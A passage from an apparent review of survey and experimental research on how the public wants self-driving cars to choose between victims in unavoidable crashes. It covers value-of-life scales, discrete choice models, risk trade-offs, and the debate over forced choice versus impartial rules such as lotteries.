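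Other studies also found a preference for sparing women. Participants in an earlier experiment by Skulmowski and colleagues sacrificed the man in about 58% of choices between a man and a woman, and the preference was clear in the 2019 study. The 2017 scale may nevertheless have put the man slightly higher because its values were inaccurate. Most of a man's opponents in that experiment were animals, objects or groups, and drivers nearly always spare a man rather than an object, so a few mistaken key presses could have moved his value above or below the woman's. More data would correct this. Alternatively, gender may affect people's choices mainly when it is the only visible difference, perhaps because they then think about which answer looks better. In that case the man would have one value against a woman and another against a deer, and more data would not produce a single number that worked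 for both.

Groups create a further difficulty. If each person has one value, it seems natural to add up the values of everyone in a group. The Swedish survey by Habla and colleagues, in which a self-driving car must kill either its passengers or some pedestrians, provides a test. With adult pedestrians crossing lawfully, their model implies that the average respondent is indifferent when

$$\text{passengers} = 3.33 + 1.05 \times \text{pedestrians}.$$

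The 1.05 means that each additional pedestrian counts for about as much as one additional passenger, as on a scale that values everyone equally. But such a scale would have no constant, and the 3.33 means that it takes about 4.4 passengers to outweigh the first pedestrian. When the pedestrians are ten-year-olds, each additional child counts for about 1.4 adult passengers, and it takes 5.9 passengers to outweigh the first child.

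The constant might reflect a reluctance to make the car swerve or a feeling that the passengers brought the danger with them, and the survey can't separate the two. It may not describe a typical person, since about half the respondents spared the pedestrians regardless of how many people were on each side. In any of these cases, software that only added up the values of the people on each side would swerve into a lone pedestrian to save three passengers, and the average respondent would object.

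### The lane in which the car started

The driving experiment had a similar complication, which is why the formula includes a starting lane. Its coefficient had a size of 0.47, so drivers choosing between two obstacles of equal value stayed in their lane about 61.5% of the time. Sütfeld and colleagues call this an omission bias, a tendency to prefer harm from inaction over equal harm from action.

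The direction of this effect is based on the paper's written description, because the published formula implies the opposite. As printed, s is 1 when the car starts on the left, and the coefficient is −0.47, so starting on the left would make a driver less likely to stay there. But the text plainly states that drivers were reluctant to switch, and the discussion section includes an interpretation of that reluctance. One of the two experiments in the 2019 study also found a preference for inaction, while the other was inconclusive. The most likely explanation is an error in the printed coding.

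An effect of this size is negligible when the choice is between a person and an object, but it matters when the choice is between two people. Suppose it applied equally to the boy and the man, whose values differ by 0.64. If the car started in the man's lane, the difference would grow to 1.11 and the driver would spare the boy about 75% of the time. If it started in the boy's lane, the difference would shrink to 0.17 and the driver would spare him about 54% of the time. Adding the starting lane to a category model with no lane terms raised its accuracy from 86.4% to 91.2%, or about 44 more choices predicted correctly. Replacing the categories with a separate value for each human, animal or object added only about four.

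### Counting years of life instead

One could also derive the values from a principle. If what matters is how much life a person stands to lose, a child's value should exceed a pensioner's by a predictable amount. Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson (2003), in *Are Some Lives More Valuable?*, tested this with a postal survey of randomly selected Swedes aged 18 to 65, of whom 1,382 gave usable answers. The survey wasn't about automated vehicles. Respondents chose seven times between two road-safety projects, each saving between one and ten people. Those saved were pedestrians or drivers aged around 10, 30, 50 or 70, though the children were always pedestrians. Participants in earlier focus groups had considered age and type of road user important, but not income, gender or social class.

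Unlike the driving experiment, this survey varied the number of people saved, so it can be used to estimate an exchange rate between lives. Respondents treated saving one 10-year-old pedestrian as equivalent to saving about 3.3 pedestrians aged 70. A Swedish 10-year-old could expect to live another 72.3 years and a 70-year-old another 14.5, so the ratio would be 5.0 if each year counted equally, an assumption Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson reject.

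A discounted version does better. It gives slightly less weight to each successive year, so that with a discount rate δ and T years left to live, a life is worth

$$V(T) = \frac{1-e^{-\delta T}}{\delta}.$$

The next table compares the survey's values for pedestrians with both versions, using an illustrative rate of 3%. All values are relative to a 70-year-old's.

| Age | Years left | Value in the survey | If every year counts equally | If years are discounted at 3% |
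|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72.3 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 52.4 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 32.9 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 70 | 14.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The discounted version fits the adults closely but undervalues the child. Matching each age exactly would require a discount rate of 1.7% for a 10-year-old, 3.6% for a 30-year-old and 3.2% for a 50-year-old. Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson suggest that respondents gave children extra value because they are less responsible for their own safety and less able to protect themselves. Life expectancy explains much of the pattern, but the type of road user also mattered. Respondents valued a driver less than a pedestrian of the same age, by 17% at age 30, 12% at 50 and 31% at 70, although both had the same number of years to lose.

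The values were fairly similar across groups of respondents, with some exceptions. Respondents with children at home valued a 10-year-old pedestrian 5.6 times as highly as a 70-year-old driver, compared with 4.5 times for those without. The form of the question seems to matter much more. Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson report that Johannesson and Johansson, who asked each person a single question about life-saving programmes, found that saving one 30-year-old was equivalent to saving 41 people aged 70. In the Swedish road survey, the figure for pedestrians was about two. Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson suspect that people who get only one question use it to say that the young should come first, whereas people who make seven choices have to weigh numbers against ages. That is plausible, but the earlier question also left the causes of death vague, and respondents may have imagined a natural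 death at 70 and cancer at 30. A manufacturer that took its scale from the earlier study rather than the road survey would value a 30-year-old about twenty times as highly relative to a 70-year-old.

### Using a scale only where rules run out

Few people propose that a vehicle should rank everyone it meets. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, Goodall (2014) would start with rules that nearly everyone accepts: prefer injury to death, prefer property damage to injury, and protect vulnerable road users first. Developers, lawyers, engineers and ethicists would agree on these rules and publish them, partly so that manufacturers could not quietly favour their own passengers. The vehicle would use a numerical measure only where the rules give no answer, for example when two options would cause similar injuries. As a possible starting point for this measure, Goodall suggests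 the value-of-life estimates that doctors use to decide who receives an organ transplant. If the rules conflict or the right action remains uncertain, the vehicle should brake and evade.

Under this arrangement, a vehicle that can avoid a cyclist by scraping a parked van does not need the scale, because the rule about property is enough. It would need the scale when it must hit one of two pedestrians and would injure either about equally, but the driving experiment provides the least support for the scale in such cases. The scale predicted choices well between a person and an object, which Goodall's rules already cover. Between two people, it is based on only a handful of trials per pair. There is also some tension in Goodall's position, since he writes that ethics would probably require giving all humans equal value, and a measure that did so could not be used to choose between two people.

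In *Response*, a reply to the philosopher Geoff Keeling, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2018) also reject copying human choices directly into cars, and describe the fitted values as a starting point. Each value is a number that people can read, so a regulator could change it, delete a factor such as age, or add a rule that overrides the model. This is an advantage over a neural network, whose thousands of weights have no meaning individually. But if a regulator deleted every distinction among humans, as the German guidance on personal characteristics seems to require, the result would be much like the category model. It would still spare a person rather than a deer. With one pedestrian in each lane, it would have only the lane terms left, and Goodall's vehicle would brake and evade.

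## Weighing injury, blame, legality and risk

A value-of-life scale gives each potential victim one number. It leaves out how serious the victim's injuries would be, who caused the danger, and whether the vehicle would have to break the law to avoid it. Researchers can study all of these together in a discrete choice experiment, in which respondents choose between options that combine several attributes, each set to one of a few levels. The researchers then fit a logit model to estimate a weight for each level of each attribute.

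The surveys look much like the Moral Machine and other conjoint experiments, but the analysis differs. An AMCE describes the average effect of a feature across the scenarios in the study. A logit weight is one term in a formula that predicts the choice between any two bundles, including bundles that nobody saw. The model adds up the weights in each option to get its utility, U. If respondents may also decline to choose, the predicted probability of option A is

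$$P(A)=\frac{e^{U_A}}{e^{U_A}+e^{U_B}+e^{U_0}}$$

where U<sub>0</sub> is the utility of declining. Among people who do choose, the odds of A over B are e raised to the power U<sub>A</sub> − U<sub>B</sub>. A change that raises A's utility by 1 multiplies those odds by about 2.7, whatever the other attributes are.

### Six attributes and a rule

In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (2025), Gros, Kester and colleagues used this method to build a formula that would let a vehicle score its possible actions. They recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus, four-fifths of them aged 18 to 24, and excluded two after attention checks. In each of 24 questions, participants chose one of two actions by an automated vehicle, or neither.

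The six attributes were physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, the victim's age, the legality of the vehicle's action, and environmental harm. In one task, both options caused a minor injury and low distress. In the first, the vehicle committed a minor infraction, did serious environmental damage and hurt someone over 80 whom another person had pushed into the road. In the second, it committed a severe violation, did minimal environmental damage and hurt someone aged 20 to 49 who was on a crosswalk and was not responsible for the danger.

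The resulting model has two stages. In the first, if one option would cause at most a minor injury and the other a severe injury or death, the vehicle takes the milder option. The second stage applies the weights only when both options are severe or both are mild, and Gros and colleagues estimated a separate set for each case.

The first-stage rule is an assumption, because no task offered a choice between severe and mild harm. Gros and colleagues left such tasks out because they expected participants to avoid the severe injury whatever else was at stake, which would have revealed little about the other attributes. Physical harm had dominated the choices in their pilot study, and every participant in the main study said that a vehicle should always take it into account. Participants could hold that view without giving physical harm absolute priority. The number of victims was not an attribute,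 so we can't tell whether participants would have accepted a severe injury to one person to spare twenty people minor ones.

### Reading the weights

In severe cases, the weight for a severe injury is 0.455 and the weight for a death is −0.697. Gros and colleagues describe the first as positive, which might suggest that participants liked severe injuries. However, every option in a severe case involves one or the other, so only the gap matters, as on the value-of-life scale:

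$$0.455-(-0.697)=1.152, \qquad e^{1.152}\approx 3.2.$$

If two options differed only in that one caused a severe injury and the other a death, the model predicts that participants would choose the injury 76% of the time. In reality, almost everyone would presumably choose it. The prediction is lower because the model was fitted to choices in which other factors also differed, and participants disagreed about those factors.

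For the other attributes, the table also shows the odds, calculated from the published weights, that participants would choose an option with the first level over an otherwise identical option with the second.

| Levels compared | Severe cases | Mild cases |
|---|---|---|
| Severe injury or death | 3.2 to 1 | – |
| No harm or minor injury | – | 3.1 to 1 |
| Moderate distress or severe trauma | 1.7 to 1 | 4.3 to 1 |
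| Victim fully responsible or pushed into the road | 4.3 to 1 | 2.0 to 1 |
| Victim over 80 or a child | 3.7 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| Vehicle acts legally or commits a severe violation | 6.5 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| Minimal or high environmental harm | 1.8 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |

Taken literally, the severe column implies that participants cared more about whether the vehicle broke the law than about whether the victim lived. That is hard to reconcile with their later answers, in which only 13% said a vehicle should always consider legality and 21% said it never should. Perhaps people do not know what drives their own choices. Gros and colleagues see a similar mismatch for age, which participants used as a criterion despite finding it troubling to do so.

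Another possible explanation is that the experiment had too few scenarios to separate the attributes. Participants saw only 12 different severe scenarios between them. The model has 14 differences between attribute levels that could affect the choice between two options, plus a possible preference for whichever option came first. Twelve comparisons cannot determine 15 unknowns, so the rest of the information has to come from the few times someone picked neither option. Some of the weights are also in an odd order. In severe cases, a minor infraction counts against an option more than a moderate one, and harming an adult aged 20 to 49 counts more than harming a child. I would trust the gap between injury and death more than the rest of the column, since the standard errors for that gap are much smaller.

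In the severe model, 13 pairs of estimated weights also had correlations above 0.8 in absolute value, and Gros and colleagues dropped or merged several parameters before testing the model's predictions. A high correlation between two estimates mainly shows that their effects cannot be separated using the data, although the researchers interpreted some of the correlations as links that participants perceive between moral concerns.

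Adding up weights may also be the wrong form for the model. Some participants said that a victim's responsibility mattered less to them when the victim was a child, but the model gives blame the same weight at every age. Other research also supports this exception. In the Swedish survey by Habla and colleagues, the average respondent gave a lone adult pedestrian about as much weight as two passengers if the pedestrian was jaywalking, and as much as about four if the pedestrian was crossing lawfully. They also cite a study of rail accidents in which people valued preventing a death about 50% less if the victim was to blame, unless the victim was a child.

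The weight given to legality may also depend on context. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 experts about an automated vehicle stuck behind a slow cyclist, with a solid double line on the road and nobody in the opposite lane. The experts consistently put safety first, but were flexible about the law where strict compliance would undermine something more important. A fixed penalty for each violation cannot represent that view, because the penalty is the same whatever the reason for the violation.

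### How well the model fits

Gros and colleagues report a rho-squared of 0.43 for severe cases and call it a strong fit. Rho-squared compares the log-likelihood of the fitted model with that of a baseline model that knows nothing about the options:

$$\rho^2 = 1-\frac{\ln L}{\ln L_0}$$

The fitted model has a log-likelihood of −523.92 over 837 choices. A baseline that treats the two actions and opting out as equally likely has a log-likelihood of 837 × ln(1/3) = −919.5, which gives the published rho-squared of 0.43. But participants hardly ever opted out, so much of the model's improvement over this baseline comes from predicting that they would pick one of the two actions. If the baseline includes only those two actions, with equal probability, its log-likelihood is 837 × ln(1/2) = −580.2 and rho-squared falls to roughly 0.10.

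This check assumes that opting out was rare, because a two-option coin flip gives it zero probability. Participants opted out in 3.4% of all choices. If the rate was the same in severe cases, a baseline that allowed for opting out would give a rho-squared of about 0.23, and the fit is modest with either baseline.

In five-fold cross-validation, the model correctly predicted 63.8% of choices, excluding those where participants opted out, compared with 50% for guessing. The single-number scale in the driving experiment reached 91%, but mostly on easy choices, whereas Gros and colleagues had removed the easiest comparisons from their study.

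Disagreement between participants limits how accurate any such model can be. Gros and colleagues measured agreement of 0.29 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 means they always agree. If participants chose each action about equally often, two of them would agree on roughly 64% of scenarios. A model that makes the same prediction for everyone must be wrong about the minority in each scenario, so it could be right at most about 77% of the time. The fitted model achieved about half of the possible improvement over guessing. Better weights could add some accuracy, but they couldn't remove the errors that come from participants wanting different things or answering inconsistently.

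### What Korean respondents wanted in a vehicle

Gros and colleagues asked which action was more appropriate. A discrete choice experiment can also ask people to choose between whole vehicles, with the crash rule as one attribute among several. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,032 Korean respondents in *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?* The vehicles differed in price, the annual probability of an accident, who was liable for an accident, how far the algorithm was personalised, and whether the vehicle protected the driver or the pedestrian.

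Whether the vehicle protected drivers or pedestrians had no significant effect on its appeal. A lower accident probability made it substantially more attractive, as did placing liability on the manufacturer or software developer instead of the driver. This is evidence that whom the vehicle protects in a crash will not determine whether people accept automated vehicles, at least when they can also see the accident probability and who is liable.

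An average weight near zero could result from some respondents wanting the driver protected and others wanting the opposite, rather than from indifference to the rule. Kim and colleagues used a mixed logit model, which lets the weights vary from person to person, and found that men, city dwellers and people on lower incomes were more likely to prefer vehicles that protect the driver. The study also measures what people would buy, and buyers have an interest in someone else being liable. Pedestrians who will never own such a vehicle might care more about the rule.

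### Trading probability against severity

The accident probability in the Korean study describes a vehicle's record over a year. Probability also matters within a single manoeuvre. Sütfeld and colleagues raised the question of whether a vehicle should almost certainly kill a dog or take a 5% risk of injuring a person. Someone who wants to minimise expected harm (severity multiplied by probability) should accept the 5% risk only if they think the injury is less than about 20 times as bad as the dog's death. For example, they might accept it if the injury would be a bruise but not if it would be the loss of a leg.

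One could instead give people absolute priority over animals, so that the car would kill the dog to avoid even the smallest risk to a person. This rule is hard to apply because all driving puts people at some risk. Krügel's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, discusses the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's point that a duty never to increase the risk of harm to others would make social life as we know it hardly possible. The Moral Machine found a strong preference for humans over pets, but its victims were certain to die, so it doesn't show how people weigh a small risk to a person against the death of a dog. The experiments below don't include animals, but they test whether people trade off the probability of harm against its severity at all.

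People who agree about outcomes can still disagree about risks. In their survey *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) compare a one-in-two risk that one person dies with a one-in-three risk that two people die. The first option has fewer expected deaths (0.5 against 0.67) but a higher probability of an accident. Krügel and Uhl argue that engineers mostly try to minimise the probability of a collision, whereas researchers who study dilemmas assume the collision will happen and consider only its severity.

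Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*, tested which of these aims the public shares. In three online studies, 1,011 US residents each judged one dilemma. According to Krügel's dissertation, 92% thought that the trolley should kill one person to save five in the standard trolley case. The figure was 91% when the five had a 1% chance of escaping, then fell gradually to 49% as that chance rose to 20%, 50% and 80%.

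The fall from 92% to 49% shows that probability changed many people's answers, but it does not show that they compared expected deaths. Five people with a 20% risk of death and one person who is certain to die both amount to one expected death, so people who counted expected deaths might split about evenly, as the participants did. But some of those who would still have sacrificed the one person may have wanted to protect the larger group whatever the odds.

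In the third study, an empty self-driving car approached a narrow stretch of road with five road workers on one side and one on the other. The probability of an accident was always 1% on the single worker's side and 1%, 0.8%, 0.5% or 0.2% on the side of the five. The answers were virtually identical to those in the trolley version. This is useful evidence against the objection that judgments about certain death are irrelevant to ordinary traffic, although the study covered only scenarios in which the participants themselves were safe.

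### Choosing a position in the lane

In a 2024 survey, Krügel and Uhl showed a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany a self-driving car between two other road users. Participants could move the car sideways in 99 steps. Moving it closer to either road user made a collision with that one more likely, and any collision would kill everyone involved. The middle position minimised the total probability of a collision.

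With one passenger in each of the other cars, participants put the self-driving car almost exactly in the middle. When one car had more passengers, they moved the self-driving car towards the other, accepting a higher overall chance of a crash to make the worst crash less likely. The shift was moderate. On the fitted line, the self-driving car was about 61 steps from the fuller car, instead of 50, when the passengers were split five to one. This shows that participants cared about severity, but not whether they gave five lives exactly five times the weight of one, because the position that minimises expected deaths depends on how steeply the risk rises with proximity.

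The results were much the same when participants had to imagine themselves inside the self-driving car, where leaving the middle also raised their own risk. A follow-up confirmed that nearly all of them understood this. Participants gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one passenger, but the difference could have been due to chance. In *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, Krügel and Uhl (2025) extended the research to eight countries and nearly 11,000 people and found very similar preferences.

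### When the risk to oneself is large

People may be less willing to protect others when their own risk is more than tiny. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) asked US participants to program their own vehicle for a case in which it must hit either a wall, endangering the driver, or five pedestrians. The risk of serious injury or death ranged from 10% to 90%. In the first experiment, with 94 participants, the driver and the pedestrians always faced the same risk. Participants became less willing to choose the wall as this shared risk rose, even though hitting the pedestrians always meant five times as many expected injuries.

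In another experiment, de Melo and colleagues asked 111 participants how high the pedestrians' risk would have to be before the vehicle should turn into the wall. The average threshold rose with the driver's risk but stayed below it, so participants gave the five pedestrians some extra weight. The researchers interpret this as a cost-benefit analysis. However, they assigned a threshold of 0 to people who always chose the wall and 100 to people who always chose the pedestrians. The smooth average therefore partly reflects participants who followed a fixed rule at a given level of risk, and it exaggerates how finely individuals weighed one risk against the other.

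### Unknown risks and bad luck

A vehicle's software will often have a poor estimate of the collision risk, or no estimate at all. In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) studied this with a car that can either brake in its lane and risk hitting a pedestrian, or swerve while braking and risk hitting a bystander on the pavement. The pedestrian's risk of being hit was 20%, 50% or 80%, and the bystander's was 50% for some participants and unknown for others. Each option endangered one person, so the option less likely to cause a collision also had the lower expected harm.

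In the study's first experiment, more than 85% of the 872 participants preferred the car to stay in its lane, according to the press release *To crash or swerve?* (Society for Risk Analysis, 2018). About 70% preferred this when the bystander's risk was unknown. Nobody wanted the car to swerve when staying carried a 20% risk and swerving a 50% risk, and participants still found staying more acceptable when both risks were 50%. Their answers depended considerably on the stated probabilities, but less so when one was missing.

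Meder and colleagues conclude that people treat braking in the lane as a reasonable default, even when it does not minimise expected harm. However, the person at risk from swerving was always on the pavement, where people don't expect cars, so participants may have been protecting an uninvolved bystander. They might have cared less about the car staying in its lane if both people had been standing in the road.

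In a second experiment, 766 participants gave their judgments after learning the outcome. About 40% thought swerving was the right policy when the car had swerved and hit nobody, but fewer than 20% did when it had swerved and hit someone. When the car had stayed in its lane, the outcome made no difference to what participants thought it should do. A vehicle that swerved to reduce expected harm would sometimes hit the bystander anyway, and support for the policy would be much lower in a survey taken after such a crash than in one taken after a swerve that hit nobody.

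## What changes when people may refuse to choose between victims

A Moral Machine player who thinks a car should ignore age still has to choose either the child or the pensioner. This is a forced choice, a question that offers only two outcomes and no way to decline or to treat both alike. The results change a good deal when researchers let people answer that the car should treat both alike. Letting people decline to answer, which doesn't express that preference, may not change much, since participants in the Dutch experiment by Gros and colleagues hardly ever answered "neither".

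### The objection to forced choice

The case against the Moral Machine's method has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In a forced choice, everyone has to spare one side, including people who think that the difference between the sides should not count.
2. Many of these people have a leaning, such as sympathy for the child, and follow it when they have nothing else to go on.
3. Researchers record such an answer exactly as they record one from someone who wants every car to favour children, and the AMCE averages over both.
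4. A large effect is therefore compatible with most people wanting cars to ignore the feature altogether.

The game makes every player pick a side and counts all picks alike. People who want a feature ignored may still lean one way when forced to choose, but that is an empirical question. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, make this plausible with the example of race, which the game left out. If players had to choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might show a racial bias, but that would not mean the players wanted racist cars.

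### Adding an answer that treats both alike

Bigman and Gray also tested the objection. They recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, in samples that roughly matched each country's population by age, gender and ethnicity. They analysed responses from the 2,352 who passed their attention checks. Participants answered eight general questions about how to program self-driving cars, one for each Moral Machine feature except species. Bigman and Gray randomly assigned 1,129 participants to choose between two answers, such as killing men to save women or the reverse. The other 1,223 had a third option, which for this question was "treat the lives of men and women equally".

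When respondents had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women. When they could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did. Because respondents were randomly assigned to one version of the question, nearly everyone in the two-answer group would presumably have chosen equal treatment too if they could. If those people had picked at random, only about half would have chosen women. So most people who want cars to ignore gender still lean towards saving women when they have to choose, as the objection requires.

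The pattern for age was similar but weaker. When people had only two answers, 96.1% chose to save children over elderly people. When they could also choose equal treatment, 77.3% did, while 22.2% chose to save children and 0.5% chose to save the elderly. The forced choice correctly showed that people with a preference nearly always favored children, but not how few people wanted the car to favor either group.

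One could object that "treat equally" was the only answer that did not mention killing. In a second study, with 843 Americans from an online panel, Bigman and Gray replaced it with an instruction to decide whom to kill and whom to save "without considering whether it is a man or a woman", with equivalent wording for the other features. The table compares the results with how often Moral Machine players spared the side they favoured, calculated from each AMCE.

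| Feature | Moral Machine players spared the favoured side | Participants in the second study wanted the feature ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 56% | 92.6% |
| Fitness | 58% | 88.8% |
| Social status | 67.5% | 84.7% |
| Age | 74.5% | 61.1% |
| Lawfulness | 67.5% | under 47% |
| Number of people | 75.5% | 17.9% |

Status and lawfulness had the same AMCE in the Moral Machine, 0.35. In Bigman and Gray's study, however, a large majority wanted cars to ignore status, while 53.1% wanted them to spare people who obey the law. The AMCE alone could not have revealed this difference. In the same study, 81.6% wanted the car to save more people. The published supplement has the entries for "more" and "fewer" swapped, as Bigman confirmed to Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), who discuss the dispute in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*.

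In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two self-driving cars to allow on the road. One considered only the situation, for example by saving more people or preferring inaction. The other also considered personal features such as age, gender and status. Most (89.9%) chose the first. This is weaker evidence about age than it looks, because someone who wanted cars to favour children but not executives could reject status only by rejecting age as well.

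### The reply from the Moral Machine's designers

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to* (2020), defend the game partly on the grounds that separate questions leave out trade-offs between features. A player who must choose between two children crossing illegally and three adults crossing legally has to weigh age against number and lawfulness, whereas Bigman and Gray's participants considered each feature on its own. Awad and colleagues add that players who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it themselves, since every scenario varied at least two features. If millions had done so, the age effect would have disappeared. They concede, however, that players could not state this preference explicitly. Bigman and Gray's two-answer results also suggest that few people ignore a feature spontaneously, although their participants had no second feature to base a choice on.

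They also argue that wording affects people's choices. Killing children to save the elderly is plainly a trade-off, while treating everyone equally sounds purely good. If the same policy were described as having the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", presumably fewer people would choose it. Bigman and Gray's second study used wording somewhere in between, and the share choosing equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study on half the questions. It fell by 16 points for age and by only 5 for gender.

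Wording may not explain the whole drop. The first study used broadly representative British and American samples, and the second used an American convenience sample, so the participants differed as well as the question. But the answers about saving many or few people strongly suggest that the original phrase misled people. In the first study, 39.7% wanted cars to treat the lives of many and few people equally, although 99.6% of those offered only two answers chose to save more people. If equal treatment meant tossing a coin, the car would kill the larger group half the time. Some participants probably meant that every life counts the same, which is a reason to save the larger group.

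Awad and colleagues also published new data from the game. After 13 dilemmas, players could open a page with nine sliders, one per feature. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and players who wanted cars to ignore age could leave or place the marker in the middle. More than 99% of the players who saw the page moved at least one slider, which gave the researchers data from 585,531 people.

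For species, number, age and lawfulness, the final positions leaned clearly to one side, and the middle was not the most common. The middle was the most common position for gender, fitness, staying on course, and the choice between passengers and pedestrians. The same was true for status, even though the same players had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas. Awad and colleagues accept that the dilemmas may have picked up a bias about status that players would not want cars to act on. Their data on status support Bigman and Gray's objection.

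Each slider started at a position that the program had estimated from the player's earlier choices, so players who had spared children would have had to contradict themselves to reach the middle. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair suspect that a wish to appear consistent held some of them back. Awad and colleagues repeated the analysis with only those players who had moved the slider in question, but some of them may have moved it only slightly. However, many players did move the status slider to the middle, even though this also meant contradicting their earlier choices. This makes it harder to attribute the lopsided age result entirely to consistency.

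A slider also measures how much a feature matters to someone, which is not quite the same as a rule for what the car should do. If a player favours children "somewhat" over pensioners, a car that must hit one or the other could spare the child every time, with a probability above one half, or only when nothing else separates the two. The position of the marker does not show which of these the player meant.

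The two teams disagree less than the exchange suggests. Both have evidence that most people want cars to ignore gender, fitness and status, and that most want cars to consider how many people are at risk. Bigman and Gray have shown that a positive AMCE is not evidence that the public wants a rule, and their samples are much closer to the general population than the Moral Machine's volunteers. Awad and colleagues have shown that the size of the majority for equal treatment depends on how researchers describe that option. The two methods still conflict mainly on age, and Awad and colleagues accept that people's preferences may not yet be settled enough for either method to measure.

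### Outrage and lotteries

De Freitas and Cikara (2021) approached the question through people's reactions to cars that discriminate, in *Deliberately Prejudiced Self-Driving Vehicles Elicit the Most Outrage*. According to Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, they found that programming a car to deliberately kill members of a particular social group outrages people, even when they like that group less. Sympathy for the victims therefore can't be the whole explanation. Killing by random choice provoked less outrage. For a manufacturer worried about a backlash, this outrage may matter more than which victim people would pick in a game.

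Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, tested whether people would choose a lottery even when it does more harm on average. Students at a German university first earned about €8.70 each at a tedious task. One student in each group of four then had to cancel the earnings of either one group member or the other two, or let a computer choose between these outcomes with equal probability. Of 50 students whose decisions had real consequences, 23 (46%) let the computer choose and 24 cancelled one person's earnings. When the loss was hypothetical, 18 of 52 (35%) let the computer choose. Bodenschatz and colleagues take this as a sign that real stakes make lotteries more attractive, but with so few people, this difference could easily arise by chance.

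The students who used the lottery knew they would learn who had lost money, so they were not trying to avoid knowing the result. They might still have wanted to avoid the decision. To test this, Bodenschatz and colleagues asked 72 other students to divide 100 points among the three possible decisions according to how moral each one was. Half of them gave the most points to the lottery, and 46% to cancelling one person's earnings. The researchers conclude that moral considerations, not avoidance, drove the choice to randomise. The ratings make a moral motive credible, but they came from different students, and someone who uses a lottery to avoid a decision may also think it is the moral choice.

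In a further survey, 389 Americans considered an empty self-driving car that had to kill either one pedestrian or two. Most (67.6%) wanted it to kill one, but 30.6% wanted it to choose at random. Choosing at random would kill 1.5 people on average instead of one. Randomising was more popular when neither option was clearly better. Another 372 people read about an algorithm that could send a specialist to either a 50-year-old with a 75% chance of survival or a 59-year-old with an 85% chance, and 51.1% of them wanted it to choose at random.

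People may also consider a lottery fair without preferring it. *Do Moral Robots Always Fail?* reports an online survey of 330 people who rated randomised decisions as the most just and morally right, although slightly more of them preferred decisions based on ethical rules. Bodenschatz (2025), in *Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems*, considers lotteries because a machine that gave its user a chance of survival might be easier to sell than one that was certain to sacrifice the user to save more people.

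### Impartiality leaves the decision open

Paulo and colleagues interpret these results differently, suggesting that people may accept random killing because a lottery was the only available answer that treated the victims impartially, rather than because they like lotteries. They take their definition of impartiality from the philosopher Bernard Gert; it also appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002). By this definition, a choice is impartial towards a group, in some respect, if it does not depend on which members of the group benefit or suffer. For crashes, Paulo and colleagues take this to mean that victims' personal characteristics must not affect the decision.

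Impartiality in this sense doesn't determine what the car should do. Suppose a woman is in the car's path and a man is in the other lane. A car that ignores gender might toss a coin, always stay on course, always swerve, or alternate between staying and swerving from one crash to the next. Each of these rules is impartial, but staying on course kills the woman and swerving kills the man. Paulo and colleagues argue that "equality" is a poor name for the third answer because participants might take it to mean an equal chance of survival, which the woman doesn't have if the car always stays on course. Similarly, according to Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving forbids weighing people by personal characteristics when harm to human life is unavoidable, but its regulation of dilemmas remains ambiguous.

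An impartial procedure can also be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a father who tosses a coin to decide which of his two sons will receive an heirloom, after promising it to one of them. The toss ignores the promise. Someone might object in the same way to a coin toss between a pedestrian crossing on green and another who has just run into the road. That could be why lawfulness was the exception in Bigman and Gray's second study. Paulo and colleagues likewise expect that people may reject impartiality when one potential victim caused the danger.

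### Inaction, random choice and alternation

To find out which impartial rules people accept, Paulo and colleagues surveyed 102 people online in November 2023. In the three dilemmas, a self-driving car could run over either a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, or a man or a woman. Participants saw each dilemma three times. They could always choose to kill one person or the other, but the third option changed each time, from inaction to random choice to alternation. Each person therefore answered nine questions, which gave 306 answers for each rule and 306 for each dilemma.

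| Answers grouped by | Share choosing the impartial answer |
|---|---|
| Rule: inaction | 76% |
| Rule: random choice | 67% |
| Rule: alternation | 61% |
| Dilemma: gender | 90% |
| Dilemma: social status | 74% |
| Dilemma: age | 41% |

Overall, participants chose the impartial answer 68% of the time. Paulo and colleagues report a statistically significant preference for impartiality across all rules and dilemmas, but they cite a test of their model's intercept, which describes only the gender dilemma with the inaction rule. They recognise that age may be an exception. In the age dilemma, 59% of answers favoured saving the child, and none favoured saving the elderly person.

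The share of people who wanted age ignored fell from 77% to 61% to 41% across the three studies as the impartial answer became more specific. That answer was "treat equally" in Bigman and Gray's first study, deciding without considering age in their second, and a concrete rule for choosing who dies in the study by Paulo and colleagues. Some people may support ignoring age until they see that it means killing the child in many cases. The samples and questions also differed in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison. However, the small sample alone does not explain the final 20-point drop, because the margin of error on the 41% is about ten points.

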